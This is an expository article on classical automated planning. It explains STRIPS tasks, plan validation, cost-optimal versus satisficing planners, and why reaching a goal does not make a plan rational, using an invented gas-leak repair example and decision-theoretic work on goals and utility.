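# Ranking plans by cost, and why achieving the goal does not make a plan rational

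## What does a planner promise when it returns a plan?

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with working out in advance which actions will bring about a given result. A planner is a program that takes a description of the present situation, a list of the available actions with their consequences, and a goal. It returns a plan, which is a sequence of actions to carry out. Researchers have built planners into robots, spacecraft and web services.

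How far a user can rely on a plan depends on the definition of success built into the planner. The usual definition requires only that the actions can be performed in the given order and that the goal holds at the end. Some planners also guarantee that no plan that achieves the goal has a lower cost.

### The STRIPS model

Most planning research uses vocabulary from STRIPS, the Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver. Fikes and Nilsson (1993) recall in *STRIPS, a retrospective* that the program grew out of work on Shakey, a robot that moved between rooms and pushed boxes. *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (Sarrof, Du and colleagues, 2026) still calls STRIPS the standard formalism.

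In *STRIPS* (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970), the program's task is to find "some composition of operators" that turns an initial model of the world into one where a goal condition is true. Planning researchers now usually call these operators "actions." One sample goal was to push a box to place b, written as a logical formula meaning "there is an object u such that u is a box and u is at b." Any box at b satisfies that formula, and the robot may take any route across the floor.

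In this tradition, a state is a list of the facts that are true at one moment. Any fact missing from the list counts as false. An action turns one state into another. Its preconditions are the facts that must be true before the action can happen. Its effects are the facts it makes true (the add list) and the facts it makes false (the delete list). The initial state describes the world before the first action. The goal is a condition that the final state must meet for the plan to succeed.

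Anything that appears on neither of an action's two lists stays the same. This convention avoided the frame problem, the difficulty of stating in logic everything that an action leaves unchanged. In an earlier system by Cordell Green, the modeller had to state that boxes stay put when the robot moves, and the program might then have to prove it again for a particular box after every move.

### A gas leak

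The following example is invented. A repair crew at depot D must stop a gas leak in a flat in building B, and the flat must be empty while they work. The crew can drive to B directly or by way of a third location, C. Six actions are available:

| Action | Preconditions | Makes true | Makes false | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive from D to B | crew at D | crew at B | crew at D | 4 |
| Drive from D to C | crew at D | crew at C | crew at D | 5 |
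| Drive from C to B | crew at C | crew at B | crew at C | 6 |
| Ask the flat's occupants out | crew at B | flat empty | nothing | 2 |
| Evacuate the building | crew at B | building empty, flat empty | nothing | 60 |
| Fix the valve | crew at B, flat empty | leak stopped | nothing | 3 |

The costs are in an arbitrary unit that combines time, money and the burden on other people. The only fact in the initial state is that the crew is at D, and the only fact in the goal is that the leak has stopped.

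Six facts allow 64 combinations, but only seven of them can arise from the initial state. The leak has stopped in two of the seven. The whole building is empty in one of these, and only the flat is empty in the other. Both count as success, because the goal contains no condition about the rest of the building.

The model represents the requirement that the flat be empty during the work as a precondition of fixing the valve. A precondition covers only the moment before the action, but that is enough here because classical planning assumes, for simplicity, that actions happen one at a time and take effect at once, and that nothing changes unless an action changes it. The model therefore rules out an occupant returning during the work, which could happen in a real flat.

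### The same model in symbols

Morales, Pozanco and colleagues (2024), in *On Learning Action Costs from Input Plans*, write a STRIPS planning task as a tuple:

P = ⟨F, A, I, G, C⟩

F is the set of facts, A the set of actions, I the initial state and G the set of goal facts. The cost function C assigns a number to each action. For the gas leak, I = {crew at D}, G = {leak stopped}, and the last column of the table lists the values of C.

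Each action a has a precondition set pre(a), an add list add(a) and a delete list del(a). It is applicable in state s if pre(a) ⊆ s, in other words if every precondition is among the facts that hold. The state that results is

γ(s, a) = (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a),

so one strikes out the deleted facts and then puts in the added ones. Now take a sequence of actions π = (a₁, …, aₙ) and let s₀ = I. The sequence is a plan if each aᵢ is applicable in sᵢ₋₁, with sᵢ = γ(sᵢ₋₁, aᵢ), and if G ⊆ sₙ. Its cost is the sum c(a₁) + … + c(aₙ).

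Ghallab, Nau and Traverso (2016), in *Automated Planning and Acting*, call any finite sequence of actions a plan and one that reaches the goal a solution. Elsewhere, "plan" often means only a sequence that reaches the goal. That is the meaning used here, and a sequence that nobody has checked yet is called a candidate. Morales and colleagues require costs to be positive whole numbers, while the transition model of Ghallab and colleagues allows zero. Ghallab and colleagues note that the meaning of the cost function is arbitrary, so it may represent money, time or anything else one might want to minimise. If the modeller supplies no costs, every action counts as 1, and the cost of a plan is its length.

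Whether a sequence is a plan does not depend on C. If evacuating the building cost 1 instead of 60, every plan for stopping the leak would still be a plan, and only their ranking could change. Morales and colleagues explain that the dynamics of the actions determine which plans are valid, while the costs determine how good each one is. They give the example of a navigation tool. The road network determines which routes lead to the destination, but the tool also needs driving times to find the best one, and these are harder to get right.

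### What a validator checks

A plan validator is a program that takes a task and a candidate plan and steps through the plan one action at a time. The best known is VAL, which Howey and Long (2003) presented in *The Automatic Validation Tool for PDDL2.1*. PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, is the common input language for planners, and the third International Planning Competition used version 2.1. The organisers had fixed the exact meaning of the language beforehand, which brought general agreement on what a valid plan is and made an automatic check possible.

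For the gas leak, take the candidate "drive from D to B, ask the occupants out, fix the valve".

1. The crew is at D, so driving to B is applicable. The new state is {crew at B}.
2. Asking the occupants out requires the crew at B, which holds. The new state is {crew at B, flat empty}.
3. Fixing the valve requires both of these facts. The new state is {crew at B, flat empty, leak stopped}.

The goal is among the facts in the final state, so the plan is valid. Its cost is 4 + 2 + 3 = 9. A candidate can fail in two ways. If the crew skips the second step, fixing the valve is not applicable, because the flat is still occupied. If the crew skips the third step, each remaining action is applicable, but the leak continues. A plan that goes by way of C, or one that evacuates the building, is valid by the same test.

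People can check a three-step plan by hand, but they need software for real plans, which can be long and come from large systems, and mistakes in safety-critical uses can have serious consequences. The validators that check plans also contain mistakes. Abdulaziz and Lammich (2018), in *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions*, found faulty plans that the validator VAL accepted as correct. They also found correct inputs on which VAL crashed and on which INVAL, a slower validator whose code follows the language definition more closely, never finished. To address this, they wrote the definition of a valid plan in a proof assistant (a program for machine-checked mathematics) and proved that their own validator conforms to it. The definition took 50 lines, compared with 224 for the corresponding code in VAL and 163 in INVAL. They caution that the comparison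 is only indicative, since the three tools support different features.

A validator checks a plan against the model, so even a flawless validator cannot detect that the model is wrong. Every model is wrong to some extent; Ghallab and colleagues describe a planning domain as "necessarily an imperfect approximation" of the actor and its environment. Nau (2025), in *Deterministic Representation and Acting*, lists what can go wrong when a robot sets out to fetch an object: the gripper slips on the doorknob, the door is locked, or a navigation error takes the robot into the wrong room. In the gas-leak model, asking the occupants to leave always works. If the real occupants refuse, the plan fails in step 2, and validation could not have revealed this.

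Fikes and Nilsson met this problem early on, because the state after one of Shakey's actions often differed from the state the planner had predicted. They added an execution monitor, which worked backwards from the goal to compute the facts that had to hold at each point in the plan for the remaining steps to succeed. After every action, the monitor looked for the latest point whose facts were all true and continued from there. The robot could then skip a step that happened to be unnecessary or repeat one that had failed. The system made a new plan only if no point qualified.

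A validator also does not test whether a plan is a good way to reach the goal. Ghallab and colleagues give an example with two robots and three loading docks, in which the first robot must get from dock 1 to dock 3. One plan drives it straight there. A second has it pick up a container, put it down and then drive there. A third takes four moves and involves both robots. All three are solutions, and deleting any move from the four-move plan would break it. VAL does report a plan's cost, but the user cannot tell from that figure alone whether a lower-cost plan was available.

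### Satisficing and optimal planners

Planning researchers distinguish two kinds of planner by what they guarantee about cost. A satisficing planner may return any valid plan, even if the user would prefer a lower-cost one. An optimal planner returns a plan with the lowest possible cost for the task, though several plans may tie. Optimal planners are less common, according to *Mission-Aligned Learning-Informed Control of Autonomous Systems* (2025).

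*Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) uses one satisficing planner and one optimal planner as baselines. The satisficing planner, LAMA-2011, trades optimality for speed. The optimal planner combines A* search with LM-Cut, an estimate of remaining cost that never exceeds the true cost. It guarantees an optimal plan if it terminates, but it may run out of time or memory first and return no plan.

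An optimal planner thus has more to prove. Dold, Helmert and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning*, list three promises: the plan is correct, no lower-cost plan exists, and any task the planner reports as unsolvable really is unsolvable. Correctness is easy to verify, because anyone can replay the plan. But the plan itself offers no evidence that a lower-cost one doesn't exist, since that claim concerns every other sequence of actions. Dold and colleagues describe certifying optimality as "still in its infancy".

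One proposal is that the planner should return a proof along with the plan. The proof rests on a statement about states and the cost of reaching them. The statement must be true at the start, when the cost is zero, every action must preserve it, and it must rule out reaching the goal for less than some bound. If all three conditions hold, no plan costs less than the bound.

The gas leak task is small enough to do this by hand. The statement is that the cost so far is at least 4 if the crew is at B, at least 5 if it is at C, at least 6 if the flat is empty and at least 9 if the leak has stopped. At the start none of these conditions applies, so the statement is true. Driving to B directly costs 4, and going through C costs more. Both ways of emptying the flat require the crew to be at B and add at least 2, which gives at least 6. Fixing the valve requires an empty flat and adds 3, which gives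 at least 9. So no plan can cost less than 9, and the plan from the validation example is optimal because it costs exactly 9. For tasks of realistic size, Dold and colleagues express the argument as inequalities over true-or-false variables, so that an off-the-shelf proof checker can verify it.

These guarantees, like validity, are relative to the model. If the modeller left out a shorter road to B, the certificate is still correct, but the crew drives further than necessary.

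### Which definition researchers used

For a long time, most of the field did without the stronger guarantee, and even without costs. In *Utility Models for Goal-Directed, Decision-Theoretic Planners*, Haddawy and Hanks (1998) reviewed the proceedings of the 1992, 1994 and 1996 AI Planning Systems (AIPS) conferences and found 67 papers that reported an actual planning algorithm and were clear enough about what counted as success. Of these, 55 (about 82 per cent) defined success as goal satisfaction alone. Eight of the other twelve used some version of the richer model that Haddawy and Hanks were proposing, in which deadlines, partly achieved goals and resource use can matter.

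The survey appears in a footnote, and the researchers who conducted it had a stake in the result because they were arguing that goal satisfaction was too narrow. Still, the margin is wide enough that a few disputed classifications would not change the overall result. The survey only describes the 1990s, though, and both Morales and colleagues and Dold and colleagues include costs in the basic definition of a task.

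Under simple goal satisfaction, as Haddawy and Hanks describe it, any plan that reaches a goal state is "equally good". This is a stronger claim than "equally valid", and a validator's result does not support it. The claim also bears on whether a plan is rational, meaning well chosen given one's aims and beliefs, because a crew that wants the leak stopped may well have other aims.

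## Why is a plan that achieves its goal not thereby rational?

A valid plan can still be foolish. Wilensky (1981), in *A Model for Planning in Everyday Situations*, gives the example of a person who needs nails and a hammer. The plan for each goal is to go to the hardware store, buy the item and come home. Carrying out the two plans separately achieves both goals, but Wilensky calls it "a terrible idea", because one trip would do. Most planners of the time could not detect the overlap if the two goals had arisen independently. Wilensky proposed giving planners principles that apply whatever the goal, such as "don't waste resources". The planner would simulate a proposed plan and, if the simulation showed waste, add the goal of avoiding it.

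The double trip is irrational by the standard of decision theory, the formal study of choice. Wellman and Doyle (1991) state in *Preferential Semantics for Goals* that rational agents choose an option they prefer at least as much as any other available. A shopper who would rather walk less fails this standard by making two trips, even though she achieves both goals.

### Four plans for one leak

The gas-leak task allows the following plans, among others. The letters of the plans have nothing to do with the letters of the places.

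| Plan | Actions in order | Number of actions | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Drive from D to B, ask the occupants out, fix the valve | 3 | 9 |
| B | Drive from D to C, drive from C to B, ask the occupants out, fix the valve | 4 | 16 |
| C | Drive from D to B, evacuate the building, fix the valve | 3 | 67 |
| D | Drive from D to B, ask the occupants out, evacuate the building, fix the valve | 4 | 69 |

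All four plans end with the leak stopped, so they score the same on the goal test. Researchers still use scores of this kind. *From Entity-Centric to Goal-Oriented Graphs* (2025), which evaluates plans that language models wrote for the video game Minecraft, gives each plan a goal satisfaction score of 0 or 1. It also checks that every step makes sense and has its preconditions met, which would exclude a step such as "mine a wooden sword". Plans A to D would pass both tests.

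Plan D contains a redundant action. If the crew leaves out the evacuation, the remaining actions, which make up plan A, still stop the leak. The crew could instead leave out the request to the occupants, since evacuating the building also empties the flat, but this saves only 2 and leaves plan C.

No step can be deleted from plan B or plan C. Without the drive to location C, the crew in plan B cannot start the drive from there to the building. Without the evacuation, the crew in plan C arrives at an occupied flat and cannot begin work. Both plans are flawed because a better one exists, and discovering this requires comparing them with plan A rather than examining their steps alone.

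Even plan A, which has the lowest cost, can be a mistake, because achieving the goal may be worth less than that cost. If the leak is tiny and the gas company is going to disconnect the building in an hour, stopping the leak may be worth less than 9 to everyone concerned. The crew should then stay at the depot, even though doing so fails the goal test.

Counting actions as well as checking that a plan achieves the goal helps little. Plans A and C both take three actions, although their costs are 9 and 67. A planner that minimises the number of actions would also choose plan C over plan B, emptying a whole building to avoid one leg of a drive.

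### What a goal leaves out

Wellman and Doyle trace these faults to the goal itself. A goal only separates success from failure, so it gives a planner no reason to choose one successful plan over another, and no guidance if every plan fails. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) discusses the "set of acceptable policies", where a policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state. Such a set likewise divides policies into acceptable and unacceptable without ranking those within either group.

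Haddawy and Hanks list four kinds of preference that a simple goal cannot express, one of which concerns time. The goal test applies only to the final state, so it cannot represent a deadline, such as having the leak stopped by noon. It also cannot require that the flat stay empty throughout the work, or that the crew stop the leak without emptying the rest of the building. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, in its section on preference, treats conditions that must hold in every state as a separate type of goal, called a maintenance goal. Its example is a robot that must bring Sam a cup of coffee and a banana without making a mess or hurting anyone.

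Simple goals also rule out trade-offs among goals. Someone who asks for three library books would usually rather have two than none if the third is out on loan, but a planner whose goal is all three finds no valid plan and brings nothing. A similar difficulty arises when a single goal can be partly satisfied. Haddawy and Hanks mention a delivery of rocks in which three tons are better than two, while anything under two tons is useless. A goal formula has only one threshold, which the modeller must choose.

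The last item on Haddawy and Hanks's list is incidental costs and benefits, which plans B, C and D illustrate. If only the goal counts, there is no reason to prefer plan A to plan C, even though A is as certain to work and costs less. Nor can one state how much extra cost a better chance of success would justify. They add that their four items overlap. For instance, one can treat saving fuel as a goal of using none, which a plan may satisfy to a greater or lesser degree.

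A modeller could make plans C and D in the gas-leak task invalid by adding to the goal a condition that the rest of the building stays occupied. But if the occupants ignored the crew's request and would only obey a general evacuation, no valid plan would remain and the leak would continue. The condition completely forbids a burden that the crew should only avoid if it can. It also doesn't distinguish plan A from plan B, since neither disturbs the neighbours.

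### Expected utility

A utility function U assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. Haddawy and Hanks treat each outcome as a chronicle, which is a complete history of the world for one way the plan might turn out. A chronicle's utility can therefore reflect delays and burdens along the way as well as the final state.

A plan may lead to several chronicles, some more probable than others. Its expected utility is the average of their utilities, weighted by probability:

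EU(π) = Σ U(c) · P(c | π),

where the sum runs over all chronicles c, and P(c | π) is the probability that plan π produces c. The chance of achieving the goal G is a simpler sum, which adds up the probabilities of the chronicles that end with G true:

P(G | π) = Σ P(c | π), over all c in which G holds at the end.

Boutilier, Dean and Hanks (1999) say that decision-theoretic planning aims to find courses of action with high expected utility, rather than ones guaranteed to achieve certain goals.

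Abel and Ho point out that a utility of 4.3 means nothing alone, because moving the zero point or changing the unit doesn't alter any preference. Suppose an agent sets failure at 0 and the best success at 100. If it gives another success a utility of 40, it is indifferent between having that success for certain and taking a gamble with a 40 per cent chance of the best success and a 60 per cent chance of failure. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that such a scale exists for any agent whose preferences among gambles obey four axioms.

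### When does maximising the chance of success suffice?

Some planners deal with uncertainty by maximising P(G | π). Haddawy and Hanks asked which utility functions make this the same as maximising expected utility. They required that, for any plans π₁ and π₂,

if P(G | π₁) > P(G | π₂), then EU(π₁) > EU(π₂).

They answer, crediting their own 1990 paper, that only a two-valued utility function meets the requirement. All chronicles that end in success must have the same utility, and all those that end in failure must share a single lower one.

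Two utility values are enough to make a plan's expected utility rise with its chance of success. If success has utility h and failure has a lower utility l, then EU(π) = l + (h − l) · P(G | π).

A modified version of the gas leak example shows why more than two values cause problems. Suppose the occupants refuse the crew's request one time in a hundred, and the plan then fails, while an evacuation always works. Failure is worth 0, a repair after an evacuation is worth 40, and a repair without one is worth 100.

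| Plan | Chance of stopping the leak | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Evacuate, then fix the valve | 100% | 1 × 40 = 40 |
| Ask the occupants out, then fix the valve | 99% | 0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × 0 = 99 |

A planner that maximises the chance of success empties the building, while one that maximises expected utility asks the occupants to step outside. With these utilities, asking is better as long as it works more than 40 per cent of the time, so the choice does not depend on the exact figure of 99 per cent.

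The argument works for any two successes of unequal value. Let their utilities be u₁ and u₂, with u₁ lower, and let f be the utility of some failure. One plan yields u₁ for certain. A risky plan yields u₂ with probability 1 − ε and f with probability ε, so its expected utility is u₂ − ε(u₂ − f). If ε is small enough, this exceeds u₁, although the risky plan is less likely to succeed. The requirement therefore fails unless all successes have the same utility.

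Failures must be equal in value too. Suppose the crew can either leave the leak alone, a certain failure worth 0, or attempt a reckless repair with a 1 per cent chance of success, worth 100, and a 99 per cent chance of an explosion, worth −1,000. The repair has the better chance of stopping the leak, but its expected utility is 1 − 990 = −989, which is lower than 0. As before, we can construct such a pair of plans from any two failures of unequal value. Finally, comparing a certain success with a certain failure shows that success must have the higher utility, which completes the proof.

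### What the proof assumes

The proof relies on the words "for any plans", because it constructs gambles that a particular task may not offer. In the original gas-leak task, actions never fail, so plans A to D all succeed with certainty. Haddawy and Hanks's requirement covers only plans whose chances of success differ, so it holds trivially here, whatever the utilities are. But this does little to support the goal test. If we also require plans with equal chances to have equal expected utility, plans A and C break the rule without any gamble.

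The two plans in the uncertain version are also fixed sequences, whereas a sensible crew would ask first and evacuate only if the occupants refused. Ignoring the small loss of utility from a refused request, that policy has an expected utility of 0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × 40 = 99.4 and is certain to stop the leak. It removes the conflict between asking and evacuating, but a planner that considers only the chance of success still has no reason to prefer it to evacuating at once, which is also certain to stop the leak but has a utility of only 40.

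Another assumption is that the goal is fixed in advance. Suppose someone draws a target at random between 0 and 100 and counts a chronicle as a success if its utility reaches the target. A chronicle worth 40 then succeeds 40 per cent of the time, and a plan's chance of success equals its expected utility divided by 100. The two criteria therefore agree for any utility function that stays within that range. The theorem is about goals such as "leak stopped", which are either met or not regardless of the draw.

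Even if an agent cannot compare every pair of outcomes, it does not follow that all successful plans are equally good. Abel and Ho cite Robert Aumann and Ruth Chang, who both questioned whether an agent can always make such comparisons. Perhaps nobody can say how a day's delay in the repair compares with an hour in the street for every resident. An agent that cannot compare some outcomes has no utility function of the usual kind, so one could reject expected utility on these grounds. But being unable to compare two outcomes is different from finding them equally good.

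The step "if ε is small enough" requires finite utilities and the axiom of continuity, under which a sufficiently small risk of a bad outcome never reverses a strict preference. Someone might reject this step and hold that any increase in the chance of success, however slight, outweighs any cost. No real-valued utility function represents that attitude, so the theorem does not apply to it, though some planners follow exactly this rule.

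### Putting the chance of success first

The rule has a technical origin. In the standard probabilistic planning problem, a planner minimises the expected cost of reaching the goal. If every policy risks reaching a dead end, a state from which the goal is unreachable, costs can accumulate without limit. Every policy then has an infinite expected cost, so expected cost cannot rank them. One remedy is to maximise the chance of reaching the goal and use cost only to break ties. *Resilient Strategies for Stochastic Systems* (2026) describes two versions of this remedy. One counts only the costs of runs that reach the goal, and the other also counts the costs of failed runs up to the point where success becomes impossible.

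Freire and Delgado (2017), in *GUBS*, illustrate the result with a person who wants to cross a river. The person is certain to get across by walking to a bridge 10,000 metres to the north. The person can also walk a shorter distance and swim, with an 80 per cent chance of moving forward at each stroke and a 20 per cent chance of drifting one cell towards a waterfall. Under the probability-first rule, the person must walk to the bridge.

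Even though the waterfall is deadly, the rule can require an absurdly long walk for a tiny reduction in risk. If the river is five cells wide and the swimmer enters 100 cells above the waterfall, the chance of drowning is below one in 10⁶⁰, yet the rule still requires walking the remaining thousands of metres. Freire and Delgado prove that for any gain in probability, however small, and any extra cost, however large, there is a problem in which the rule requires that extra cost for less than that gain.

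*Monte Carlo Tree Search Algorithm for SSPs Under the GUBS Criterion* (Crispino, Freire and Delgado, 2024) gives a more ordinary example. A traveller is at home at 11 a.m. and must be at the airport by 11 p.m. Leaving at once gives a 99.9 per cent chance of arriving on time, and leaving two hours later gives 99.8 per cent. Under the probability-first rule, the traveller must always leave at once, though most people would probably choose to spend the two hours at home.

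One might defend the rule by saying that success matters more than anything else. Freire and Delgado show that this does not follow. Their alternative, GUBS (Goals with Utility-Based Semantics), computes the utility of a history as

U = u(C) + K if the history reaches the goal, and U = u(C) if it does not,

where C is the accumulated cost, u is a bounded function that falls as cost rises, and K is a fixed bonus for success. If K is larger than the whole range of u, every success is better than every failure, even a success at enormous cost against a free failure. An agent with these preferences can still accept a slightly lower chance of success in return for a large saving. The gas-leak figures have the same feature, because both kinds of repair are better than failure, yet asking the occupants has the higher expected utility.

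The size of K determines how much probability of success the agent will give up for a lower cost. Freire and Delgado compare a policy that succeeds 90 per cent of the time at a cost of 1,000 with one that succeeds 89 per cent of the time at a cost of 1. If u has a range of 1 and K is above 89, the agent chooses the first policy, whatever the costs. If K is only 1, the agent may choose a lower-cost policy even if it is half as likely to succeed.

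This suggests that the chance of success is a reasonable stand-in for utility when successes differ little in value compared with the gap between success and failure. If every success is worth between 95 and 100 and every failure 0, a less reliable plan can be better only if its chance of success is more than 95 per cent of the other plan's. In the gas-leak example, where successes range from 40 to 100, that threshold falls to 40 per cent. Wellman and Doyle doubt that such limits hold in general, because when an agent has several goals or competing aims, differences in other features of the outcome can exceed any fixed limit. For instance, an evacuation in which someone breaks a hip may well be worth less than 40.

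### Goals as preferences, other things being equal

Wellman and Doyle wanted to keep goals but define them in terms of preference. The obvious interpretation, that an agent prefers every outcome that achieves its goal to every outcome that does not, is too strong. Their example is a hungry monkey whose goal is to have bananas. Outcomes with bananas differ in how long the monkey took to get them, how good the bananas are and whether it slipped on a peel. In some outcomes without bananas, the monkey wins the state lottery ten years later. Many outcomes that achieve the goal are therefore worse than many that do not.

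Their own definition compares outcomes only when everything else is the same. They describe each outcome by whether the goal γ holds and by a residual r, which covers everything else the agent cares about. Then γ is a goal if

(γ, r) is at least as good as (not γ, r)

for every residual r that can occur both with γ and without it. The goal is strict if, for at least one r, the agent actually prefers the outcome with γ. Other circumstances may make a goal irrelevant, but they may never reverse the preference.

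For the gas leak, the residual r includes whether the residents are in the street and how much the crew has spent. Under the definition, if the residents are at home either way, a stopped leak is at least as good as a continuing one. If they are already outside, it is also better to have the leak stopped. The definition does not imply that stopping the leak justifies sending them outside, because that changes r.

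Wellman and Doyle extend the definition to plans with predictable results. One plan ranks at least as high as another if it achieves every goal the other achieves and both leave the same residual. Under this rule, we cannot use the goal of stopping the leak to rank plan A against plan C, or even plan B, because their residuals differ. Nor can we use it to rank any of the plans against staying at the depot, since every plan costs at least 9. Taken strictly, then, the goal alone is never enough to recommend that the crew leave the depot. That would also require preferences about the residual, and Wellman and Doyle conclude that goals are not an adequate basis for rational action on their own.

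Whether something is a goal can also depend on how one describes the outcomes. Wellman and Doyle give the example of a person who prefers to wear a raincoat when out in the rain and not to wear one otherwise. If "out in the rain" is a separate attribute, neither wearing the coat nor leaving it off is a goal. But if the description lets the coat vary only while it is raining, wearing it becomes a goal. They suggest looking for something more fundamental, such as staying dry.

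"Flat empty" is much like the raincoat. The crew wants the flat empty during the repair, and the occupants want to be in it the rest of the time. The more fundamental aim is that nobody gets hurt. Planners routinely break a goal into subgoals, but Wellman and Doyle prove that the parts of a combined goal need not be goals themselves. A planner that treats "flat empty" as desirable in itself has no basis for avoiding plans that also empty the other flats.

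### Why planners keep goals

Goals have survived these objections because they help planners find plans. Haddawy and Hanks, despite their criticism, give three uses for goals. A goal is a concise way to communicate what counts as success, and it is usually easier to state than a utility function. It limits the search to what is relevant. It also sets a horizon, since the planner can ignore anything that happens after the goal is achieved.

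In the gas leak example, a planner can start from "leak stopped" and look for actions that make it true. Only fixing the valve does, and that requires the crew to be at the building and the flat to be empty. The planner then looks for actions that make those facts true, and so on back to the initial state. If the model also contained hundreds of actions for painting walls or servicing the van, the planner would never need to consider them. But this method does not favour plan A over plan C, because asking the occupants to leave and evacuating the building both make "flat empty" true, so they are equally relevant.

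An unrestricted utility function offers no such starting point. In the worst case, the planner can find out only which of two finished outcomes is better. It must therefore write two complete plans, work out everything that could happen under each, discard the worse one and try again. It cannot judge a half-built plan or tell which step to repair. The function is also hard to obtain, because a complete one covers every gamble over every possible outcome.

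The form of a goal can matter even when its meaning stays the same. Abel and Ho compare the goal of eating out less with the goal of cooking at home more. Both call for roughly the same behaviour, but cooking at home is probably the better starting point for a plan, because it is easier to think of one dish to cook than of the many restaurants to avoid.

Numerical scores also have limits. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns from numerical rewards, the reward at each step usually depends only on the current state, not on earlier history. Abel and Ho report a theorem that some divisions of policies into good and bad match no reward function of this type. For example, a crew might be required to drive out and back by the same road, either the northern or the southern one, while the state does not record which road it took on the way out. Together, the two same-road trips contain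 one northern and one southern drive in each direction. The two mixed trips, which go out by one road and back by the other, contain the same four drives, so the total reward for each pair is equal. The same-road trips therefore cannot each score higher than both mixed trips.

Wellman and Doyle define goals only in terms of desirability, but they note that adopting a goal also involves some commitment to pursuing it. They think this commitment is part of what makes goals useful, because it fixes some features of the outcome and leaves the planner fewer to weigh. They call goals a "computationally useful heuristic approximation" to preferences, meaning a shortcut that designers can check against the preferences it stands for.

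Haddawy and Hanks tried to keep the advantages of both approaches by building utility functions around explicit goals. In the simplest version, the utility of a chronicle is a weighted sum,

U(c) = k₁U₁(c) + … + kₙUₙ(c) + kᵣUᵣ(c).

Each term from U₁ to Uₙ measures how far the chronicle satisfies one goal, and Uᵣ measures the use of resources such as time, fuel and money. The weights determine how much of one term the agent will give up for another. The sum is appropriate only if the value of satisfying one goal does not depend on the others. For example, a truck that is fuelled but not loaded may be useless, so "fuelled and loaded" has to be a single goal.

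The planner can still reason backward from the goals in this model and use the utilities to compare unfinished plans. *Utility-Directed Planning* similarly gives each goal a value that stays constant until a deadline and then declines. It combines backward reasoning with hand-written rules that guide the search, and argues that these make optimal planning practical for this class of utility functions. Haddawy and Hanks describe two working planners that use their model, though they call the evidence of efficiency preliminary.

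## How does a minimum-cost score rank candidate plans?

Minimum-cost planning ranks valid plans by the sum of their action costs, c(π) = c(a₁) + … + c(aₙ), with the lowest sum first. In the gas-leak task, this puts plan A (asking the occupants to leave, 9) ahead of plan B (the detour, 16), plan C (the evacuation, 67) and plan D (asking and then evacuating, 69). The ranking excludes sequences that do not stop the leak, such as staying at the depot, which costs 0.

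Adding up the costs of a plan's actions makes sense only if each action's cost doesn't depend on what else the plan contains. Keyder and Geffner (2008) describe this additive model as a generalisation of the classical model, in which every action counts equally.

The minimum-cost plan is not always the obvious one. *Answer Set Planning Under Action Costs* (Eiter, Faber and colleagues, 2003) uses a well-known riddle in which four people, who need 1, 2, 5 and 10 minutes to cross a bridge, must all cross it at night. The bridge holds two people at a time, a pair walks at the slower person's pace, and anyone crossing needs the only lamp. If the fastest walker escorts the others one by one, the crossings take 2 + 1 + 5 + 1 + 10 = 19 minutes. They take only 17 minutes if the two fastest cross first (2), the fastest brings the lamp back (1), the two slowest cross together (10), the second-fastest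 brings the lamp back (2) and the two fastest cross again (2). Both plans involve five crossings, so counting crossings would rank them equally.

### What the ranking depends on

If a modeller multiplies every action cost by the same positive number, every plan's total is multiplied by that number too, so the ranking stays the same. For example, the crew gets the same ranking whether it counts in minutes or hours.

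Adding the same amount to every action is another matter, because longer plans then pay it more often. Aghighi and Bäckström (2015), in *Cost-Optimal and Net-Benefit Planning*, give the general formula. If each action's new cost is c′(a) = λ·c(a) + b, then

c′(π) = λ·c(π) + b·|π|,

where |π| is the number of actions in the plan. The constant b could stand for a fixed overhead, such as a form that the crew has to fill in after every action. In the gas-leak task, plans B and C tie when b is 51, and any larger overhead puts the evacuation ahead of the detour:

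| Plan | Number of actions | Original cost | Cost with 52 added to each action |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 9 | 165 |
| B | 4 | 16 | 224 |
| C | 3 | 67 | 223 |
| D | 4 | 69 | 277 |

Plan A ranks first whatever the overhead, because no other plan is cheaper or shorter. In other tasks, the overhead can change which plan ranks first. In an example from *Cost Optimal Planning as Satisfiability* (Abdulaziz, 2021), one can get from one state to another by two actions that cost 1 each or by a single action that costs 3. Without overhead, the two-action route is cheaper, at 2 against 3. With an overhead of 2 per action, it costs 6 and the single action costs 5, so the single action ranks first.

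### Cost, number of actions and number of steps

Ghallab and colleagues distinguish three properties of plans. A plan is minimal if it no longer reaches the goal once any one or more of its actions are deleted, shortest if no plan has fewer actions, and cost-optimal if no plan costs less. Plan A has all three properties. Plan B is only minimal. Plan C is minimal and shortest, but far from cost-optimal. Breadth-first search tries all sequences of one action, then all sequences of two, and so on, so it always returns a shortest plan, which for the gas leak could be the evacuation.

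Eiter and colleagues also combine the criteria, looking for the cheapest of the shortest plans or the shortest of the cheapest plans. In Abdulaziz's example, the first rule selects the single action and the second selects the two-action route.

Some planners count steps instead of actions. A step is a set of actions that can happen at the same time because they do not interfere with one another. In plan D, the crew can ask the occupants to leave and evacuate the building in the same step, because neither action undoes anything the other needs. Plan D then has three steps, like plans A and C, while plan B has four because of its detour. A planner that minimises steps would rank the highest-cost plan joint first and plan B last, even though plan B has the second-lowest cost.

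Subbarao Kambhampati objected to this measure in a blog post after the 2006 International Planning Competition, *On the suboptimality of the Optimal Planning Track at IPC* (2006). Kambhampati complained that the organisers had first let entrants choose what to optimise, and that several had chosen the number of steps because it was the easiest thing for their planners to guarantee. Many of these were SAT planners, which turn the question "is there a plan with at most h steps?" into a logical formula, pass it to a general-purpose solver and raise h until the answer is yes. Packing several actions into a step keeps h low and the formula small. Kambhampati argued that the only reasonable measures for classical planning are based on cost, and that counting actions is the special case in which all actions cost the same. Planners that could guarantee the lowest cost were in effect shut out, and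 some people had concluded that optimal planning meant SAT planning.

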